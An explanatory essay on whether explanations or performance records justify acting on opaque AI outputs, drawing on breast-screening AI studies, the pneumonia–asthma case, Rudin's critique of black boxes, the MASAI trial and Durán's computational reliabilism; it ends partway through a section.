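# Explainability, Accuracy and Reliability as Grounds for Trusting AI

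## Black-box models and the two questions about trusting them

In artificial intelligence (AI), a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Many of the most capable AI systems are black boxes, and hospitals, armies and public authorities have begun to use them. People disagree about what would justify acting on such a system's output. Some want an explanation of the output, while others want evidence that the system is right often enough and consider an explanation welcome but unnecessary. A separate disagreement, often confused with this one, is about whether anyone should *trust* such a system or only rely on it, as one relies on a thermometer.

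Suppose a hospital runs a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on the X-ray images from its breast-screening clinic. The program labels each woman's scan "recall" or "clear", with no explanation. It labels one scan "recall", but the radiologist can see nothing wrong in it. If she calls the woman back, the woman faces more tests and some frightening days, quite possibly for nothing. If she ignores the label, a tumour may grow until the next screening round. What would justify the radiologist in acting on the program's result?

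The case is close to real practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Many of the researchers work at Google. The system takes the four standard images and returns a decision, with suspicious regions marked. It caught 54.1% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of the healthy women, compared with the reader's 95.2%. But the National Health Service's screening software required an "assessment reason" for every recall, and the AI system did not provide one.

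Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI to support radiologists in breast cancer screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers and radiologists without it found 73.8%, with no difference in false alarms (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so its figures do not show what the software would achieve alone.

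### Why the weights do not explain the output

A programmer could write a rule for the same job, such as recalling the woman if the image shows a mass above a certain size with an irregular edge. Somebody chose each condition for a reason, and a radiologist who disagrees with a decision can find the condition that led to it.

Engineers don't write out a neural network's behaviour in this way. They choose its general layout and a training procedure, then feed it scans whose outcomes they already know. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. After training, the network uses these weights to turn a new scan into a verdict. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes today's largest models as webs of billions of adjusted connections that no human can easily decipher.

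Even if the hospital obtained the full list of weights, it would learn very little from them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives two reasons. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and the operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning that no single operation stands for anything a person has a word for. One weight may multiply a number that depends on the brightness of a few hundred pixels, but no weight means "irregular edge". So an engineer can say in general terms what the network does (it multiplies, adds and passes the result along) and still be unable to say why it classified this scan as "recall" rather than "clear".

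The same gap makes errors hard to foresee. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Engineers usually discover such mistakes by testing, because they can't predict them by inspecting the network.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in a 2004 book, called this condition epistemic opacity. He refined the idea in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all.

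Under both definitions, a system is opaque to somebody, and under the weaker one it is opaque to them at a particular time. A written screening rule is opaque to a radiologist who has never read it, but she can read and understand it in an afternoon. However much she read, neither she nor any team of humans could follow every step the trained network takes from the pixels to its output.

The weakness of this definition is the word "relevant", as Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide a computation into a few large steps, a scientist can know something about each of them, so the computation no longer looks opaque. If we divide it into millions of single additions, the scientist can't know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque *to the degree that* humans find it difficult to know and understand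 why its outcomes arise.

Beisbart was writing about simulations too, but the amendment suits the scan classifier well. The radiologist does not understand why the classifier's calculations should indicate possible cancer, even though nobody doubts the arithmetic, which a second computer could check. In what follows, opacity means that a person cannot know all the steps of a process that matter to its result. As Beisbart points out, people want to know those steps in order to understand why the result came about.

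### The terms, with the scan classifier as the example

**Accuracy** is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. If the classifier correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 old scans, its accuracy on those scans is 94%. Accuracy can mislead when the condition is rare. In the British study, 2,001 of the women, or 1.7%, had a cancer that the study counted. A program that cleared every woman would score about 98%, while the AI system and the first human reader both score about 94%, based on the published figures. Medical studies therefore report *sensitivity*, the share of cancers caught, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people correctly cleared, instead.

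**Reliability** is a system's tendency to give correct or acceptable outputs across the conditions in which people will use it, not only on one test. NIST, the United States standards agency, uses a similar definition from engineering, in which an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions.

A system that does very well on accuracy tests can still go wrong on new data. Kelly and colleagues also ran their system silently alongside the normal service at 12 London sites. It still ranked scans well by risk, with an area under the curve of 0.98 on both the old scans and the new ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). But the team had set the threshold for a recall using scans from 2016, and by late 2023 it was wrong. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8%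 and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team reset the threshold after about two weeks. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the cause, since in the older data the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

A software update can also change the figures. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two releases of one mammography model. The newer release gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. Both releases gave their highest score to about 45% of the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds.

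An **interpretable model** is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. For the breast clinic, it might be a table that gives points for the size of a mass, its edge and the woman's age, with the clinic recalling her if the total is above a fixed number. The radiologist could redo the calculation on paper.

A **post hoc explanation** is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a well-known method called LIME, which fits a small, readable model to the opaque model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single case. If the opaque model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME may list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. For a scan, the counterpart would be a coloured overlay on the parts of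 the image that weighed most in the verdict. (The regions that Google's system marks are a borderline case. A marked region directs the radiologist to a place in the breast, but she still has to work out for herself what is supposed to be wrong there.)

A system is **explainable** if people can account for its outputs in terms they understand, either because the model is interpretable or because a post hoc explanation is available.

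**Reliance** is acting on the expectation that something will perform, regardless of any motives it may have. A radiologist who books a biopsy because a classifier flagged the scan is relying on the classifier.

**Trust**, on most philosophical accounts, is reliance plus something more. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) sorts accounts of this extra element into two families. Affective accounts add an expectation of goodwill, and normative accounts add an expectation that the trusted party will honour a commitment. The usual test is whether a person may fairly feel betrayed when things go wrong, as when a friend gives away her secret, or only disappointed, as when an elevator breaks down. If the scan classifier misses a tumour, disappointment seems the fitting response. If the manufacturer knew that the classifier missed tumours of that sort and kept quiet, the radiologist has been betrayed by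 the people responsible, not by the classifier.

**Trustworthiness** is the quality of deserving trust. Ryan notes, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that people may trust deceivers and fail to trust honest people. A hospital, for example, may trust a careless manufacturer with a good sales team and turn away a careful one. Whether the classifier itself could be trustworthy depends on which account of trustworthiness one accepts. *Beyond the algorithm* describes Simion and Kelp's account, in which a thing's function gives it obligations, and the thing is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet them. On that account, a classifier built to find cancer could be trustworthy without having any goodwill.

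### Warrant and aim

The radiologist's case raises two questions. The *warrant* question is whether the radiologist gets good grounds for accepting the flag from an explanation of it or from the classifier's record of performance. The *aim* question is whether hospitals, manufacturers and lawmakers should try to bring about trust in such systems or reliance on them as things that work.

Durán defines two answers to the warrant question. The first, which he calls transparency, holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did follow that path. Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, drops that condition and holds that the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm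 is one whose outputs are true most of the time and whose makers specified, coded and maintained it with the help of recognised indicators of reliability, such as formal methods, metrics and expert judgement.

So a radiologist who accepts the transparency view wants to learn that the network responded to something in the tissue, and not to a quirk of the scanner. If she sides with Durán she wants to know, among other things, how often the classifier's flags have turned out to be right on scans like this one. ("Like this one" is a demanding phrase, given what happened to the recall rate between 2016 and 2023.)

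Buijsman distinguishes having grounds to believe the flag from being entitled to use the classifier. The radiologist might have excellent grounds for thinking that the woman has cancer while the hospital still owes her a reason for what it does to her. Much of the case for explanations concerns this obligation, whereas critics of requiring them often argue from outcomes. They also commonly argue that doctors cannot always explain their own decisions.

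An expert group advising the European Commission has made "trustworthy AI" the aim. Ryan replies that AI is something people can rely on but not something they can trust.

It is easy to slide from one question to the other. A radiologist who says "I don't trust that thing" may mean that it misses too many cancers, that it never gives a reason, or that it is a machine and trust is for colleagues. A better test result speaks to her first complaint and does nothing for the last. Nor does an answer to the warrant question settle the aim question, and all four combinations are open:

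- *Explanation, with trust as the aim.* A doctor might hold this who wants to treat the classifier as a colleague, and who expects colleagues to give their reasons.
- *Explanation, with reliance as the aim.* Buijsman's argument, that people often make worse decisions with an accurate system when they have no explanations, would suit someone who wants explanations purely as a means to better results and has no wish to trust software.
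- *A performance record, with trust as the aim.* *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, points out that people ordinarily take themselves to trust a car because it is nearly new and well maintained, and someone who accepts that way of talking can say the same of a well-tested classifier.
- *A performance record, with reliance as the aim.* This is the natural position of a hospital engineer who buys the classifier as she would buy a blood analyser, on its test results and its service contract.

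### Language models and agents

The scan classifier is an easy case in one respect, because it has a single narrow job and it eventually becomes clear whether it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks, where the system flags findings in images or during procedures, from open-ended reasoning, where a clinician turns unstructured information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit on perceptual tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy, which researchers have tested in randomised trials.

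Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and reply in words, do open-ended work. Suppose the same hospital asks one to read a woman's notes and propose a treatment plan. Two good oncologists might write different plans, so there may be no single correct answer, and someone has to decide which plans are acceptable before anyone can give a reliability figure.

Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with some autonomy, and longer tasks give them more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A good record on single steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent will get the whole task right.

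Unlike the scan classifier, a language model will generate reasons for its treatment plan, in fluent medical prose, whenever a doctor asks. These reasons are post hoc explanations that come from the same kind of opaque process as the plan, so the doctor needs grounds for accepting both the plan and the reasons.

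## The case for accuracy without explanation

A hospital that doubts a program's explanations could ignore them and judge the program on its results. The best-known argument for doing this in medicine is a 2019 essay by the philosopher Alex John London in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. London argues against requiring an explanation from every medical AI system, though he does not call explanations worthless. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 papers, names him as the figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy first. It found no consensus among the papers and no movement towards one over time.

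### London's argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Medicine often lacks knowledge of causes. Doctors frequently do not know how a disease develops or why a treatment works.
2. Where that knowledge is missing, the results of careful tests are better founded than the theories that are supposed to explain them.
3. A less accurate tool harms patients, because it misses disease or sends healthy people for unnecessary tests. Anyone who prefers such a tool has to show a benefit that makes up for the harm.
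4. So a blanket demand for explainable AI in medicine is unwarranted.

Premise 1 goes back at least to Aristotle, who described the *empiric*, a person with long experience and no theory, who knows that chicken keeps people healthy but not why. A pure theorist, who knows that lean meat is healthy but not that chicken is lean, may well give worse advice. Structural engineers have both kinds of knowledge, so they can explain why an arch will bear its load. Doctors are often closer to the empiric. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

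To support premise 2, London cites explanations that led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Large doses of vitamins also seemed plausible, but researchers had to stop a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not. London also notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most have a theory behind them.

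The drug examples show that not knowing how a tool works doesn't disqualify it, but they don't show that one good test is enough. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas the mammography system that Kelly and colleagues tested in London would have recalled far too many women once the scans differed from those of 2016.

London agrees, but he sets strict conditions. Regulators should confine each system to specific tasks for which it has been shown to be accurate and reliable, much as a drug's label lists the illnesses it treats. Developers should test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics and look for the limits beyond which it fails. Before a hospital adopts it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and measure outcomes that matter to those patients. After adoption,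 someone has to keep auditing it as clinical conditions change.

The argument also assumes, as London states near the start of his essay, that the most powerful methods often achieve their accuracy by being less explainable. If an equally accurate explainable tool were always available, requiring its use would not make patients worse off.

### What five percentage points are worth

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. A black box with 95% sensitivity detects 95 of them, and an interpretable model with 90% sensitivity detects 90. If both have 94% specificity, each wrongly flags 594 of the 9,900 healthy people. The interpretable model therefore misses five more sick people without reducing false alarms, which comes to 500 people per million screenings. London has this kind of loss in mind when he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal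 prejudice", unless there is some assurance of a benefit to offset it.

The calculation assumes that specificity is equal, that both sensitivity figures hold for this clinic and its patients, and that earlier detection would benefit the five people. Equal specificity matters a lot because a drop of one percentage point would mean recalling another 99 healthy people.

The example also assumes that doctors act on the two tools in the same way. If they follow every correct flag from the interpretable model but dismiss six in a hundred of the correct flags from the black box, the black box leads to about 89 diagnoses and the interpretable model to 90, which erases the black box's five-point advantage in the laboratory.

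### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project from which the usual counterexample to London comes. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one set of patients they had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors.

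Another method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

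The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients. They dropped the networks anyway and used logistic regression, because they could not know what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects people from pneumonia.

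Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients using a more flexible kind of readable model. It draws a separate risk curve for each factor and charts for a few pairs of factors, then sums the results. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. A doctor who spots a curve like that can delete or redraw it.

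London argues that the mistake in this story was to consider the model for a decision that its data did not support, whereas people usually conclude that hospitals should not use models they can't read. The data recorded which patients died *given the care they received*, and the asthma rule predicts that correctly. The data could not show which patients would die if the hospital sent them home, which is a causal question. London's remedy is to validate a model for one exact decision and use it only for that decision. He adds that readable models carry a danger of their own, because people who can see an association may take it for a cause.

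Caruana accepts much of this. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the original model "correct for actuarial use", meaning a health insurer could use it unchanged, but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. The 2015 paper also warns against reading its curves as evidence of causation.

London is right about what went wrong, but his remedy would have been a dangerous way to find out. A test on held-back patients would have missed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had gone to intensive care too. A prospective trial could have exposed what the researchers found by reading a rule, but only by sending asthmatic patients home.

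The researchers could have found the asthma pattern without a readable model. An analyst might compare death rates condition by condition, or run the same patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without. This is feasible with the 46 factors in the pneumonia data, though testing combinations of factors would soon become laborious. A readable model can also miss patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that nobody in the 1990s noticed the chest-pain pattern because the rule-based system had not learned a rule about it, although the neural network had probably learned the pattern.

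So London's diagnosis still holds, and the case supports a weaker version of the usual lesson. Developers need some way to look for dangerous patterns before patients are exposed to them, and a readable model is a very good one. The case gives much less support to a rule that the tool in daily use must be readable or give a reason for every output.

### Three supposed needs for interpretability

Maya Krishnan took the argument beyond medicine in a 2020 paper. She considered three reasons people give for needing interpretability: to justify believing an output, to detect discrimination, and to reconcile a machine's judgement with a human's when they disagree. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), Krishnan's general position is that the concept is poorly defined, that people want it mainly as a means to other ends, and that they would do better to pursue those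 ends in whatever way works.

Krishnan distinguishes what causes an output from what justifies accepting it. If a colleague explained her answer by describing which of her neurons had fired, her account could be complete and true and still not tell you whether to believe her. Similarly, a trace of the scan classifier's calculations doesn't tell the radiologist whether to believe its output. A record of correct results may give her better grounds for belief, which is also the idea behind Durán's computational reliabilism.

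This argument counts against only one kind of explanation. A report that the network had responded to a metal clip in the image would also be a causal explanation, and it would give the radiologist good reason to ignore the flag.

Krishnan advises pursuing the goal directly, which for discrimination suggests an audit. A hospital can compare the share of cancers that the classifier misses in different groups of women without knowing anything about its weights. Opponents of an explainability requirement often make this point, according to the review of 34 papers. The review also says that explainability does not improve the data from which a model learns. An audit may find more discrimination than inspecting the model would, since a model can treat a group badly without containing any factor that names that group.

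But an audit relies on recorded outcomes, which can mislead, as the asthma case shows. An audit of the pneumonia networks would probably have found their predictions for asthmatics accurate, because asthmatics did die less often. The same could happen wherever past treatment differed between groups.

Reconciliation is the hardest of the three for Krishnan's side. Suppose a radiologist sees a normal breast but the classifier flags the scan for recall. She could check how often past scans that the classifier flagged and a human reader cleared turned out to show cancer. Hospitals could collect this figure, and it would be useful, but an average doesn't show whether the classifier has reacted to the scar from an operation last spring. She knows about that operation, and the classifier has no information about it. If she knew what had triggered the flag, she could tell whether this was an ordinary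 disagreement or one where she had the better information.

Grote's position in *The Allure of Simplicity* fits this result. He holds that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may keep us from making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or from getting good decisions out of clinician and machine together. A performance record is fairly direct evidence of whether the model works on other data, but it is less useful for deciding how clinician and machine should settle a particular disagreement.

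### Does explainability cost accuracy?

London's argument depends on explainability reducing accuracy. Many people in the field assume that it does. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote the American defence research agency DARPA, which said there is "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability when it announced a research programme on explainable AI in 2016.

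In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She has in mind mainly structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. On such data, she says, simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly.

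Rudin bases part of her argument on the idea that many quite different models can fit the same data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand. Such a model may not exist, though, and if it does, someone still has to find it.

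The results that Caruana and colleagues published are what one would expect if she is right. They give the area under the curve for five methods on two tasks, predicting death from pneumonia and predicting whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Risk curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
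| Risk curves with pairs of factors | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The most accurate of the five models on pneumonia is readable, and on readmission the best readable model is practically as accurate as the best opaque one. Logistic regression, the simplest method, is the least accurate on both tasks, but a slightly more complex readable model makes up the difference.

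Rudin also argues that reading a model helps people improve it. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. The researchers might never have noticed this with a black box.

The review of 34 papers makes a logical point on the other side. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can be at most as accurate as the best algorithm overall. This is true but of little use to a hospital, which has to choose among the algorithms people have built from limited and messy data, rather than the best that could exist. The point also allows for the two to be equally accurate, which is all that Rudin needs.

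INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports a comparison of simple and opaque models on nearly 100 standard data sets, from areas including pricing, bankruptcy and medical diagnosis. On almost 70% of them, a simple model could replace the opaque one without loss of accuracy. The article also cites COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict future arrests, which has proved no more accurate than a model that considers only age and criminal history.

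In the remaining 30% or so of the data sets, simplicity did reduce accuracy. A more recent paper, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), also found that interpretable models were less accurate than opaque ensembles, which pool the predictions of many models, but it describes the loss as limited.

The same paper reports that Bell and colleagues (2022), in a study of public-policy decisions, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes. The trade-off is usually measured by labelling some types of model "interpretable" and comparing their scores with the rest. If Bell and colleagues are right, this method may not measure explainability at all.

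Whether the readmission model counts as readable depends on the standard used. Caruana and colleagues call it intelligible, despite its more than 4,000 terms, because a doctor can list the few that matter most for one patient. The INSEAD article says that people can comprehend models with only about seven rules or nodes. A reader who accepts the first standard will conclude that readability did not reduce accuracy on that task, but by the INSEAD standard there may be no readable model in the comparison.

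Simple models do worst on images. A points table for breast screening needs the size of the mass and the shape of its edge as inputs, so someone has to read the scan before the table can be used. The INSEAD article accepts that black boxes may be superior for images, audio and video, and that they may sometimes be the only feasible option in image-based diagnosis and generative AI. But Hatherley and colleagues report that Rudin and Joanna Radin point to several studies in which researchers built interpretability into image-recognition networks without much loss of accuracy. Those networks are still far more complicated than a points table.

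London's assumption is therefore fairly plausible for the scan classifier but rather weak for a program that predicts risk from a table of test results. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model matches its accuracy. London could accept this for tabular data without giving up any of his premises, since using an equally accurate interpretable model would not harm anyone.

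### Why clinicians might still prefer a readable tool

Hatherley and colleagues argue that even if a black-box system is more accurate, doctors may prefer an interpretable one, and may be right to.

They first point out that doctors may not use a tool they dislike, and an unused tool can't help detect cancer. Designers therefore have a reason to make tools readable even if the preference for readable tools is a prejudice. They also question whether doctors always want accuracy. In a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some medical practitioners wanted the AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge for themselves. One practitioner said the second kind of tool "doesn't have to be very accurate".

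Doctors' reluctance to use opaque tools may make it sensible to build readable ones, but it does not show that the doctors are justified. If surgeons had refused to give up radical mastectomy, hospitals would have had to plan around their reluctance, but it would not have been an argument for the operation.

Hatherley and colleagues' more serious argument is that accuracy is a property of the software, but whether patients benefit depends on what doctors do with its output. They cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. In the screening example, dismissing six flags in a hundred was enough to cancel the black box's advantage. Hatherley and colleagues turn London's phrase against him, concluding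 that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes could be a "lethal prejudice" too.

This argument shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common, because a readable tool leads to better decisions only if doctors can use what they read. The review of 34 papers cites findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones and that inaccurate predictions can mislead them. These findings cast doubt on the hope that explanations will let clinicians catch the errors. Patients also may not share the doctors' preference. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a citizens' jury study in which people were less likely to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

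The two sides disagree less than their exchange of insults suggests. London asks for prospective trials that measure how patients fare, and the results of such trials would reflect any aversions the doctors have. If radiologists ignore a black box's correct flags, they will find fewer cancers in the trial than the laboratory figures suggested. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a hospital should do before a trial, when it has a promising accuracy figure but doesn't know how its staff will respond. Hatherley and colleagues have a strong argument here, because the figure alone doesn't show that the black box will do patients more good.

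### The MASAI trial

In 2022 Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI had benefited patients. Breast screening has since provided some. The Swedish MASAI trial by Gommers and colleagues is a good example of the validation that London asks for.

The trial used Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network. Like other networks of this type, which are common in image recognition, it is opaque. Transpara gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan.

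*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis put the figures at 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

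Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. These are typically more aggressive, and a program that catches dangerous tumours earlier should leave fewer of them. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 in total) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (93 in total).

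This is a drop of 12%, but it could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was *not much worse*, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The upper bound of 18% falls just inside that limit, so the trial showed that interval cancers did not rise by 20% or more while the radiologists' reading nearly halved.

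More encouragingly, the gain in sensitivity with AI support was statistically significant and held across age groups and levels of breast density. It also held for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to where they started. There were 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the other group. The researchers present this comparison as descriptive only, so it is at best a hint that the extra detections were the ones that mattered.

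MASAI meets several of London's conditions. It tested one specific task prospectively against standard care, and its main outcome is closer to patients' health than an accuracy score on old scans. It also partly addresses the objection from Hatherley and colleagues, because the trial measured how radiologists performed with the software, and they evidently did not ignore it so often that it became useless.

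The trial did not compare the black box with a readable model, so it doesn't show what using one would have gained or lost. The radiologists also had marks on the scans showing where to look, not just the system's verdicts. And the trial took place within one country's screening programme, while London asks for validation across the range of places where people will use a system.

A larger test is under way in Britain. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The National Health Service had begun recruiting by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

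## Reliability as a reason to believe an output

The MASAI trial measured how well radiologists did with an opaque program over many thousands of scans, but a radiologist at work has to decide whether to believe one flag on one scan. Why should the program's past success justify her in believing the flag if she can't say how the program arrived at it? Philosophers had an answer decades before anyone applied it to AI.

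### Process reliabilism

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed *process reliabilism* in 1979. On this theory, a person's belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones (Frise, 2018). For example, beliefs based on eyesight are usually justified, unlike guesses.

The believer doesn't have to know any of this. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but couldn't say which features they went by. On Goldman's theory, they are still justified in believing the friend has arrived, because their way of recognising faces usually works. The theory is a form of *externalism*, which holds that a belief can be justified by facts the believer has no access to. *Internalists* disagree. *Reliabilism*, a Gifford lecture, describes internalism as a loose family of ideas about a believer's special access.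 An internalist would want the radiologist to have a reason she could give a colleague who asked.

If she has read the test results, she can cite them as her reason without explaining the network. An internalist can therefore agree with London that a good record is enough.

### Durán's two definitions

Durán bases computational reliabilism on Goldman's theory. Set beside his definition of transparency, it asks much less of the believer:

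| | Transparency | Computational reliabilism |
|---|---|---|
| A person is justified in believing an output if and only if | someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the algorithm's path to the output, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm followed that path | a reliable algorithmic system generated the output |
| What the radiologist herself must have | reasons to believe in the path | nothing, as the definition stands |

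A system is reliable only if its outputs are true most of the time and its makers followed the recognised indicators. Durán uses "true" broadly, to include outputs that are scientifically valid or adequate for their purpose.

A radiologist who has studied the classifier's test results but knows nothing about how it works is not justified in believing its output under the transparency definition. Under Durán's definition, she is justified if the classifier is reliable, but she would be equally justified if she had never looked at the results, which creates a problem discussed later.

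### From simulations to hospitals

Computational reliabilism began as a view about computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, held that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. In their example, after a machine makes a good espresso, the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if it is unreliable and made the first one by luck.

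They name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation, checking a program against known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result comes from the core of a model or from an arbitrary simplification in it. The other two are expert knowledge and the history of successful and failed implementations.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medicine. In their example, an AI system calculates chemotherapy doses, and the staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable, although nobody can follow its calculations. They also argue against transparency. If the hospital buys a second program that draws heat maps of what influenced the first program's output, the staff need grounds for believing the heat maps, and the second program may be as opaque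 as the first. This is a good argument against unchecked post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to interpretable models such as points tables, which people can read without a second program.

Durán and Jongsma think that a justified belief in an algorithm's output does not determine what to do. For example, an algorithm may reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would be putting safety first.

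Late in the paper, they add transparency to the list of indicators, calling it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. This is odd, because their abstract says computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. They leave the relation between the two for another occasion.

By the time *Beyond transparency* was published in 2026, the view had changed in two ways. Durán now applies it to the whole "algorithmic system", which includes the people and practices around the program. He has also redefined reliability. His earlier unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, described the view as frequentist, so that reliability depended on how often the outputs were good. In the chapter, he prefers *propensity*, meaning how often the outputs would be true over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have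 come up yet. A classifier that has been right about 200 easy scans has a perfect frequency so far, but its propensity could still be poor.

### Three types of indicator

Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán needs signs of it. He compares algorithms with microscopes, which scientists trust because of their optical design, the skill of the observers, and a community that can judge the observers' claims. The four sources from 2018 have become three types of indicator.

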